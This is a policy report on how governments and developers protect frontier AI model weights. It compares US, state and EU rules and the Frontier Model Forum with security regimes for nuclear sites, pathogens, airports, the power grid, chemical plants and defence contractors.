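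New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it close to California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. It shortens the time for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, companies choose their own level of protection.

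The federal government wants to displace state laws of this kind. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the effort depends on the courts or Congress. If the state laws were displaced without a federal replacement, developers would lose their main legal duties in the United States to describe how they protect their model weights and to follow those descriptions. Replacing both laws with a single federal standard that was at least as strong could instead make protection more even.

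### The European Union

European law goes further by requiring developers to secure their models as well as describe their security. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It sets no minimum revenue and also applies to companies based outside Europe.

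The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing is optional, but companies that refuse are still subject to the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

A company that signs this chapter must name the attackers its defences are meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. OpenAI's public framework does not name any attackers, so the code should have required the company to tell European officials something it has not told the public. A company has to include states only if it expects them to attack. It makes that judgement first, though officials can question it.

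The code's suggested measures include encrypting weights, vetting staff who can reach them, checking training data for signs of tampering, and running security reviews and mock attacks. A company may use other measures that achieve the same aims. The code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This fits the earlier argument that stealing such a model would cause almost no additional harm.

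A company must also send officials a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt. The European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million per violation.

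The main weakness is that the Act does not tie the word "adequate" to RAND's levels or to a particular test, so a company and the AI Office could disagree for a long time about whether SL3 was enough. European officials are also far from most of the data centres and engineers in question, and the AI Office has no counterpart to the NSA's specialists in breaking into networks.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

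Developers also cooperate without governments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about flaws, threats to their models and worrying new capabilities.

Such sharing is useful against distillation because each company sees only its own customers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that leading Western developers pledged earlier in the year to work together against it, but that copiers have begun to buy records of other people's conversations with the models, held through legitimate accounts. Developers watching for fraudulent accounts would see nothing unusual, even if they shared what they saw.

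The forum cannot require members to protect their model weights to a particular standard or fine them for withholding a warning. A company may hesitate to share details of a breach with its closest competitors, who could use them to win its customers. Sharing works best when the information helps every member without embarrassing any of them, such as a new trick that people copying models use to open accounts.

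### Where the instruments overlap and where nobody is responsible

The table shows what each instrument does about four kinds of attack and two kinds of attacker. "Own promises" means a company must publish its practices and follow them but can choose how strong they are. "Help" means a company can accept or refuse government support.

| Instrument | Theft of weights | Secret modification | Theft of insights | Distillation | Insiders | State attackers |
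|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | During review only | None | None | None | During review only | None |
| CAISI agreements | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Help | Help | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| NSPM-11, contract terms | None | Required for national security use | None | None | None | Required for national security use |
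| White House accord | None | Indirect | None | None | None | None |
| SB 53 | Own promises | Own promises | None | None | Own promises | Not specified |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Own promises | Own promises | None | None | Own promises | Not specified |
| EU AI Act and code | Required | Partly required | None | None | Required | If the developer expects them |
| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings | Warnings | Not specified | Warnings | Not specified | Warnings |

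The overlap on theft of weights is useful because the laws have different weaknesses. California can penalise a company for breaking its promises but cannot require those promises to be adequate. The EU can require adequate protection, but its officials may struggle to judge from a distance whether a company has it. A company that gave California and the EU conflicting accounts would risk trouble with both. If the federal government overrode the state laws, the EU duty would still apply to any American developer that sold its models there.

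Several bodies also check what models can do, including the NSA, CAISI and the auditors under the accord. Some overlap is useful because one team may find a dangerous ability that another missed. But more evaluations of a model's hacking skills don't help protect its weights, and each body that receives the model has to be secure too.

No one has a binding duty to protect insights. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 could help a company guard them, and ordinary trade secret law lets prosecutors punish a thief afterwards, as they did with Ding. The EU might require a particular developer to defend against the most capable states, but in the United States that defence depends on a company accepting help from agencies that may not have offered any.

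The table has no column for chips and other supplies because every instrument in it is addressed to developers or government agencies. Nvidia signed the accord, but the commitments concern companies that train and deploy frontier models, and they do not include making processors resistant to physical attack. Contractors such as Mercor have no duties under the accord either, although a developer might pass some of its duties on to them by contract.

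Capability test results also don't change how much security a developer must have. The Congressional Research Service worried that the executive order would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, but this gap would remain even if all of them did. Suppose the NSA found that a new model could break into well-defended networks. It could designate the model, ask to examine it for 30 days and perhaps press the company to delay the release, but the order would never require the company to guard the model any better than before.

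## How do governments secure nuclear material and dangerous pathogens?

Under US law, anyone who wants to hold bomb-grade uranium or live plague bacteria needs the government's permission, and the more harm the material could do, the better they must protect it. The nuclear and pathogen programmes have both run long enough to show what a central standard can achieve and how it can fail.

### The attacker a nuclear site must defeat

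The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civil nuclear sites in the United States. Its security rules start from a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, including their equipment and tactics. The NRC publishes a general version and keeps the details secret. The regulations have included these descriptions since 1979, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

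The threat depends on what a site holds. Power reactors must be able to stop saboteurs who want to cause a release of radiation. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also be able to stop thieves, because they handle material that could go into a nuclear weapon: plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched to at least 20% uranium-235. The strictest rules apply to sites with at least 5,000 grams of such material, which the regulations calculate as follows:

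amount = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Two kilograms of plutonium need the same protection as five kilograms of uranium-235. Smaller amounts and less enriched uranium need less. Under this graded approach, sites spend the most on guarding the material that would be most useful to a thief.

The design basis threat specifies which attackers the defences should be able to stop, whereas RAND's security levels leave this open. The NRC sets the threat for nuclear sites, so the owner cannot plan for a weaker attacker to save money.

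A separate NRC rule exempts reactor owners from defending against enemies of the United States, such as foreign governments, because that is the job of the armed forces. The same exemption would suit AI badly, since foreign states are among the most likely thieves of frontier models. A government could require AI developers to defend against states, but it would then probably have to supply part of the defence itself.

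Regulators can change the threat that sites must prepare for, but not quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered sites to prepare for stronger attackers in April 2003, about nineteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It made similar requirements permanent in a 2007 regulation, *Design Basis Threat*. Lyman (2026) points out in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC assumed a larger attacking force but never required defences against aircraft or drones. Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has campaigned for stricter nuclear security for more than twenty years.

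### Mock attacks on reactors

To test whether guards can defeat these attackers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, at each plant every three years. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors first toured the site, studied its defences and rehearsed attacks on a model of the plant. Then, with help from US special forces, they wrote scenarios that targeted the plant's weaknesses.

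A mock attack team later tried to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the pool that cools its used fuel. Electronic equipment simulated gunfire and explosives. Other guards continued to protect the plant during the exercise.

| Result | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
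| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set before the guards stopped them | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed the whole target set | 2 |

The two failures came from at most two of the 18 sites inspected, or 11%. There were only eight failures between 2018 and 2025, and none in two of those years. Results used to be much worse. According to Lyman, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had tested 57 plants by 1998, and 27 of them failed even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. The tests, the rules and the plants' defences have all changed since then, so the improvement is not due to testing alone. However, the NRC's *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program* says that exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a plant's written plans.

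The tests are less strict and less independent than they appear. All eight failures led to findings of "very low" significance, which need no further action from the regulator once the plant has fixed the problem. The nuclear industry also manages both teams that play the attackers. Its lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, runs one, and two plant owners run the other, although NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both.

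The NRC publishes the number of mock attacks that defences fail to stop, but gives the details only to Congress, in a confidential annex. The public can therefore learn how often defences fail without learning how to get past them. AI developers could report their own mock attacks in the same way.

Cybersecurity, the part of nuclear security most like protecting AI, accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, compared with five from the mock attacks. Nearly all the findings were minor. The NRC has decades of practice in checking fences and guards, but it began this series of cyber inspections only in 2022, so it expects the number of findings to fall.

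Plants must also check people's backgrounds before giving them access, test staff at random for drugs and alcohol, and limit working hours so that guards and operators are not too tired to do their jobs.

### Pressure to relax the rules

According to Lyman, the poor results of the 1990s embarrassed the nuclear industry, which pressed the NRC to end the tests. The NRC did so in 1998 but reversed the decision after staff took their objections to the press. It was then preparing to let plants test themselves while its inspectors watched, until the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. In 2005, Congress made the NRC's mock attacks a legal requirement.

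The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has now returned to the idea. Its commissioners decided in *Staff Requirements* (2026) that after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, plants will run the exercises and inspectors will only observe. These exercises lack three safeguards against conflicts of interest: an independent attack team, standard equipment, and scenarios written by the regulator. Lyman doubts that the change is legal.

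In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also proposed, in *Modernizing Security Requirements*, to reduce random drug testing for most employees and let plants escort construction workers instead of putting them through a screening programme. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how much weight it gives to future savings. NRC chairman Ho Nieh argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past.

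The low failure rate gives the NRC some reason to reduce the burden on plants. But plants achieved that rate while they expected outsiders to test them, so it is weak evidence that they would do as well without those tests. The change also shows a risk of central control, since a regulator's bad decision can weaken every site in the country, rather than just one company's sites as it would if each company set its own standard.

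### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, so the NRC does not regulate it. Its security budget for 2012 was about $150 million. In the early hours of 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that held the uranium. They defaced the outside and hammered on the wall, but did not get in.

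The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms worked but almost everything after that went wrong. A camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Another camera showed the activists, but the officer operating it did not notice them. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to drive to the scene noticed the activists only when they walked up to the car and surrendered.

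Before the break-in, the NNSA considered Y-12 one of its better sites. Its ratings came from federal officials' reports, which summarised the contractors' self-assessments. Officials on site knew repairs were falling behind but believed a new oversight system prevented them from ordering the contractor to act. Responsibility was also split, with one contractor maintaining the cameras and alarms and another employing the guards.

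Government ownership had not made security standards or protection uniform across sites. The Department of Energy required sites to begin repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours, but the NNSA's policy set no time limit. Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical, although a similar weapons site in Texas did.

A month after the break-in, the Department of Energy sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. One inspector found a copy of the next day's test in a patrol car. Guards and their supervisors had shared the test and its answers, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). The inspectors had sent the test to the contractor to check for mistakes, because federal officials at such sites often knew too little about the guards' work to check it themselves. The guards' employer denied any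 intention to cheat, but the Inspector General found the denial hard to believe.

Y-12 had government ownership, written rules and plenty of money, so none of these is enough for good security. No one outside its contractors both knew enough to judge the defences and had the authority to demand repairs. Such people could be even harder to find in AI, where most experts work for the companies that a regulator would have to check.

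### Licences for dangerous pathogens

In 1995, a man with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail from a US laboratory supplier. Congress responded the following year by ordering controls on shipments of dangerous pathogens, but laboratories could still keep the pathogens without registering. After someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession and use, and barred certain people from access to the pathogens. The resulting Federal Select Agent Program began in 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together.

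The programme starts with a list of pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus, smallpox and ricin. To hold anything on the list, an organisation must register each agent, the rooms where it will be kept, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Inspectors visit before approving the registration, usually return for a full review every three years, and can also arrive unannounced. Any transfer to another laboratory needs approval in advance.

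The FBI checks each person's records and repeats the check every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 organisations had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. The programme barred 18 people that year, mostly because of their immigration status or criminal convictions.

Like the NRC's rules, these are graded by risk. In 2010, President Obama ordered officials to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, which are now known as Tier 1 agents. About half of the registered organisations hold one. The order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also warned that differences between agencies' rules and inspections could make compliance so costly and complicated that researchers would give up legitimate work. A common standard was therefore partly meant to reduce the burden on laboratories.

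Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. Eight of the losses were due to errors in their records, and they recovered the agent in the other case. They also reported 273 releases, which include accidents such as needle pricks and spills, but none made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 190 of the releases, often because a hospital had not expected to find a dangerous microbe in a patient's sample. A register of known holders misses some places where a hazard can appear, and California's revenue threshold for AI developers leaves a similar gap.

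The system can be slow. In 2024 the programme approved an application it had received in 2019. Officials must review the list every two years. APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's inspection service, removed five agents in the latest change, which took effect in January 2025.

### The anthrax letters and the limits of vetting

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist responsible for the flask, had sent the letters alone. The FBI had earlier investigated another scientist, Steven Hatfill, but cleared him.

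Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) reported that an independent scientific panel had found the laboratory evidence insufficient by itself to prove his guilt. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory before the letters went out.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker had permission to handle the anthrax, and guards and locks would not have stopped him. CBS News' *Panel* covers a review by psychiatrists and other experts, who found that Ivins had a long history of mental illness that should have kept him from working with anthrax. He left this history off his annual medical forms. He named a former psychiatrist in other paperwork, but background investigators never contacted her. The Army gave him a security clearance in 2004,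 three years after the attacks. Colleagues saw his condition worsen in his last months at the laboratory and did not report it.

The panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the case, so the review was not fully independent. Its findings about the missed checks would matter even if Ivins was innocent, because the Army failed to follow up on information it already had.

The FBI check that Congress introduced after the letters might not have stopped him either. It covers records such as criminal convictions and court rulings on mental illness, and would miss treatment that a person kept private. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must therefore also assess whether staff are suitable and keep watching for problems, which still depends on colleagues reporting them.

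AI developers would face the same difficulty if a foreign state recruited one of their existing employees. A check of public records would probably find nothing, and a check repeated every three years might come too late.

### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

In June 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax to other CDC laboratories after using a method that might not have killed it. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though nobody became ill. A few weeks later, government scientists near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room. Their laboratory was not one of the only two allowed to keep smallpox under an international agreement.

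In 2015, the Department of Defense discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for more than ten years, believing it was dead. The department first counted 86 laboratories that had received it, but the total later more than doubled.

The CDC helped run the Select Agent Program, but writing rules for other laboratories had not made its own safe. The anthrax shipments also revealed a gap in those rules. A laboratory that declared a sample dead no longer had to treat it as dangerous, but there was no common standard for killing the bacteria or checking that the method had worked. Regulators added requirements for both in 2017. Because the rules were set centrally, the weakness had spread widely, but officials could also correct it everywhere.

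AI has close parallels to both failures. A developer might wrongly believe it had removed a model's ability to help make weapons, and then protect the model less. A dangerous model would then be easier to steal, so somebody should test whether the ability is really gone. Copies of model weights forgotten on an old server or a researcher's laptop resemble the smallpox vials. A register would omit them because nobody would know they were there.

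### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

| Feature | Nuclear material | Pathogens | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief make more? | No | Yes, by growing it | Yes, by copying the file |
| Does an inventory reveal a theft? | Usually | Not if the thief takes a few drops | No, because the original remains |
| How often do people need it? | Mostly stays in storage or a reactor | For particular experiments | Constantly, on many computers |
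| How quickly does its importance change? | Over decades | Usually over years | Within months |

Nuclear sites can weigh their material and investigate if some is missing. Model files stay in place when a thief copies them, so an AI developer has to watch for unusual copying and large transfers instead. Recovering a stolen file is also less useful than recovering nuclear material, because the thief may have kept another copy.

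Pathogens are a closer comparison to AI model weights than uranium is. Someone who took a tiny amount from a flask of anthrax could grow more, and the laboratory's records might still look correct. This is one reason the Select Agent Program controls people as well as vials. But growing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon takes skill, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run stolen weights.

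Nuclear material and pathogens are also easier to keep in storage than commercial AI models. A factory can lock uranium in a vault for years, and laboratories completed only 188 transfers of listed pathogens in 2024. A commercial AI model has to run all day on computers in several data centres to serve customers. Developers could keep a few unreleased models almost as isolated as a pathogen in a freezer, but the models would then be hard to use for research.

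A fixed list of models would also work badly. Anthrax is about as dangerous as it was twenty years ago, while a frontier model may stop mattering within months, once anyone can download an equally capable one. New models can become dangerous faster than officials can update a list, as the UK's test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the NRC abandoned a security rule it had first proposed in December 2007. An AI regulator would need to choose which models to regulate by what they can do, act through quick orders, and stop regulating models that no longer matter.

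### Which tools AI could borrow

Having officials define the attacker that facilities must defend against would work well for AI too, because it would stop each developer from choosing its own. Officials would have to revise the description far more often than the NRC does, and include attackers who use AI. Graded protection also suits AI, and the strictest rules would apply to the few models that would help a thief most. The grades would depend on a model's tested abilities rather than on weight, as they do for nuclear material.

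Outside tests are probably the most useful tool for AI security to borrow. The NRC's mock attacks found problems that written plans did not reveal, while Y-12's own contractors gave it high ratings. AI testers would need to try to copy or secretly change a model, as well as enter the building, and would need enough technical knowledge to design the tests without the developer's help. There are far fewer frontier developers than registered laboratories, so a small team of experts could test every developer more often than once every three years.

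Vetting would help most with the small group of people who can copy a model's full weights or change its training. It would be much harder to apply to the many employees who know valuable algorithmic insights. Nuclear law deals with a similar problem by making nuclear weapon designs secret, even when a private researcher works them out. Applying the same rule to AI research would stop some leaks, but it would also prevent researchers from sharing many ideas with ordinary commercial uses.

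## What happened when many private operators had to meet one security standard?

Before the US government set a common security standard for each industry, airlines, power companies, chemical manufacturers and defence contractors protected themselves in their own ways, as frontier AI developers do today. The programmes for airlines and power companies are still running in full. Congress let the one for chemical plants expire in 2023, and the Pentagon suspended a central part of the one for defence contractors in July 2026.

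### Airport screening

From 1973 until 2001, airlines were responsible for screening passengers and generally hired security companies to do it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the rules and tested the screeners. Every airline formally had to meet the same standard, but each decided how much to spend on meeting it.

Airlines spent little on security screening. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Aviation Security* (2000) that annual screener turnover at large airports was often above 100%, and above 400% in at least one case. Many screeners earned the minimum wage or close to it, and GAO noted that they could often earn more in an airport fast-food restaurant.

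In FAA tests, screeners missed 13% of dangerous objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2001). The FAA restricted the results from 1997, but admitted that performance was unsatisfactory. In September 2001, GAO told Congress that screeners did much worse when tests more closely resembled what a terrorist might try. Most of the other countries GAO visited made airports or the government responsible for screening, instead of airlines. GAO also reported that in joint tests in 1998, one country's screeners found more than twice as many objects as American screeners.

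After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over screening. The high turnover was a key reason for making the screeners federal employees, according to the Congressional Research Service. The TSA deployed more than 50,000 of them at over 440 airports (GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening*). Passengers pay part of the cost through a ticket fee, and taxpayers pay most of the rest. Low-paid screeners and lax rules had both weakened security before the attacks. Passengers were allowed to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so even a screener who made no mistakes would have let a hijacker take one on board.

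Federal screening also did badly in tests. In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*). That September, the department's inspector general, John Roth, reported on tests at eight airports and blamed the technology, human error and TSA's procedures. "We found layers of security simply missing," he said, according to The Washington Times (2015).

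FAA inspectors had used test objects to check whether the airlines' screeners complied with the rules, while the 2015 testers were trying to beat the system. The 96% failure rate therefore doesn't show that federal screeners were worse than the airlines' screeners, who missed 20% in 1987. GAO's warning about realistic tests suggests that the airlines' screeners would also have done much worse on them. But the 2015 result shows that a single agency with a large budget and uniform procedures can have a serious weakness at dozens of airports at once.

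Having one agency in charge made it clear who had to respond. Roth testified that the secretary of homeland security summoned the TSA's leaders within 24 hours of receiving preliminary results, and the agency's acting head lost the job. It is harder to tell whether screening then improved. Roth (2016) told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* that his office had carried out eight rounds of covert tests between 2004 and mid-2016. After a later round, officials classified the results and disclosed only that there were eight recommendations. A member of Congress who heard the details called them disturbing, according to International Airport Review.

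Congress also ordered a trial in which private companies did the screening at five airports under federal supervision. A consultant found that private screeners did better than federal ones at Kansas City and about equally well at San Francisco, but had too little data to compare them at the other three airports (The Washington Times (2004)). GAO reported that private and federal screeners performed similarly and that both had weaknesses.

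Both groups worked under the same federal rules, so this trial could not show whether a common programme was better than a patchwork. It also could not properly compare public and private employers because, GAO found, the TSA had not designed it to do so and gave the companies little freedom to try their own methods. The trial suggests only that who employs the screeners may not matter much once everyone follows the same procedures.

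### Electricity

American power companies share a grid, so a fault at one can cut power to another's customers. Until 2005, they followed voluntary reliability rules written by an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC).

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down. The local company's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread across eight states and into Canada, and about 50 million people lost power. A joint US-Canadian investigation found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. Its first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory, with penalties.

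After the 2003 blackout, Congress passed a law in 2005 to make reliability standards compulsory for the power grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) put the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in charge of writing the standards, and in January 2008 FERC approved the first compulsory cybersecurity standards. The blackout was an accident, but it gave Congress a reason to create a system that could also deal with hackers.

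Industry specialists draft each standard, and companies and other interested groups vote on it. NERC's board then adopts it and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can order NERC to deal with a particular danger but cannot write the standard itself. Regional bodies audit the companies under NERC's supervision, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Most utilities can recover compliance costs through customers' bills.

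This arrangement makes good use of industry expertise, but companies can shape the rules in their own favour. The first cyber standards applied only to "critical" assets, and each company decided which of its assets were critical, so a company could comply by deciding that almost none were. In 2009, NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that only about 29% of the companies that owned or operated power stations had reported any critical assets. Later versions replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, which sort control centres, power stations and substations by how much damage their loss could do.

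The law also excludes local distribution networks, because individual states regulate them. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by breaking into distribution companies. A similar attack in the United States would hit networks that the federal standards mostly don't cover.

Regulators enforce the standards. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations at a utility it did not name. There is much less public evidence about how well the standards stop attacks. No known cyberattack has caused a major blackout in the United States, but none had before the standards either.

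### Chemical plants

Before 2007, most chemical plants had no federal security standard. The main trade association required its members to follow a security code, but other companies could ignore it. After September 2001, officials feared that terrorists might attack a plant or steal chemicals to make a bomb, and Congress authorised federal rules in 2006.

The resulting Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) covered only plants that officials classed as high-risk, based mainly on how much of certain chemicals they held. By 2023, these made up about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. Each plant had to meet 18 standards in areas such as fences, access, staff checks and cybersecurity. The standards described what a plant had to achieve, and the owner proposed in a security plan how to achieve it.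 Federal inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a plant to fix problems.

Under the programme, the government also checked workers and unescorted visitors against its terrorist watchlist, which private companies cannot see. It checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or about one in 38,000. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. That is cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, but being on the list does not show that anyone was.

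Officials had trouble showing that the rest of the programme worked. CISA, the agency in charge, said that security at high-risk plants had improved by an average of nearly 60%, according to HSToday. But HSToday had earlier reported GAO's finding that the department's performance measure did not capture how much a plant's vulnerability fell after it carried out its plan. The standards also fell behind the threat, as officials had still not updated the programme's 2009 cybersecurity guidance ten years later (Defense Daily's *DHS Needs To Review Cyber Security Guidance For Chemical Facilities, GAO Says*).

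The programme ended on 28 July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul argued that the programme was a burden. The Congressional Research Service noted that some members of Congress also doubted its effectiveness and thought it overlapped with other rules.

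Plant owners have decided their own security since then. Inspectors had been making about 160 visits a month (Kinnard and Santana, Associated Press), and within six months of the lapse they had missed more than 900 (3E). By then, about 54,000 people had gained or sought access without a watchlist check. A CISA official thought the checks would probably have found at least one suspected terrorist in that time (Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*). This fits the programme's earlier rate of 13 matches in 500,000 people, which would produce 1.4 matches among 54,000.

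The industry wants the programme back. Company representatives told GAO that losing the watchlist checks was their biggest security problem. GAO recommended voluntary checks, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected the idea. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency has greatly reduced the voluntary support it offered after the lapse. The programme had still not returned in November 2026 (CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*).

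### Defence contractors

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive military information on their own computers. Foreign states try to steal this information. Since 2016, contractors that handle non-public government information have had to meet 15 basic security requirements, and the Pentagon has demanded 110 for more sensitive information. For years it mostly relied on companies to declare their own compliance. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements.

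In response, the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. It kept largely the same requirements but changed who checked them. After complaints about cost and complexity, officials reduced its five levels to three:

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who was to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
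| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | A private assessor every three years, or the company itself in less sensitive cases |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

Self-assessments became a condition of some contracts in November 2025, and outside certification was due to follow a year later. On 13 July 2026, the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, suspended the certification phase. Officials also told staff to remove outside certification from existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Companies must still protect the information and assess themselves, and the government still assesses some of them.

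Cost was one reason. The Pentagon had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The federal Small Business Administration put the cost of outside certification at up to about $593,800 per small firm, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). About three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers are small. Some told Reuters that the cost and the long wait for an audit were making them reconsider defence work (CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*).

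The gap between the two estimates is somewhat suspect, because the higher figure may include the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. If so, some of that money would pay for protection that companies had already told the government they had. A high bill for certification may then be evidence of unreliable declarations as well as expensive certification.

The other reason was a shortage of assessors. By December 2025, the programme's accreditation body had authorised 92 assessment firms. If each completed one assessment a week, they could certify about 14,000 companies in a three-year cycle. More than 120,000 small contractors would have needed an outside assessment or a self-assessment, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. In March 2026, GAO warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for dealing with a shortage of assessors. Four months later, the Pentagon's memo on the suspension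 cited "severe shortages" of them (SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*).

The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments on CMMC reform, and over half supported the pause (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026)). The Pentagon formalised the pause on 3 September. In late October, its reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

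Many contractors have carried on regardless. In a summer 2026 survey by the assessment firm Redspin, 78.2% of respondents already had outside certification or were still working towards it (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Only 10.6% of subcontractors said the larger companies they supply had paused the requirement. Redspin sells assessments, and companies that care about certification may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the survey suggests that a standard can last for a time without government backing if large customers want it.

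The Pentagon also offers free help, which few companies use. In August 2025, the NSA had about 1,600 participants across its services for contractors, such as threat intelligence and automated mock attacks. That is less than 1% of the 200,000 suppliers. Not all of them need this help, but low uptake could also limit the voluntary security partnerships that the White House has offered to AI developers.

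### Who writes, pays, tests and leaves

The table compares the programmes, including the chemical one as it was before it lapsed and CMMC as the Pentagon planned it.

| Industry | Who writes the rule | Who pays | Who tests | What happens to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | The federal government | Passengers and taxpayers | Government undercover teams | Small airports get federal screening too |
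| Electricity | The industry, with FERC's approval | Mainly customers | Regional bodies under NERC | Less critical sites have lighter duties, and local networks are exempt |
| Chemical plants | The federal government, but plants chose their methods | Companies paid for protection, and the government for inspections | Federal inspectors | Duties depended on the chemicals a plant held, not its size |
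| Defence contractors | The Pentagon, using another federal agency's standards | Contractors | Contractors, private assessors and the government | Duties depend on the information held, and some firms consider leaving |

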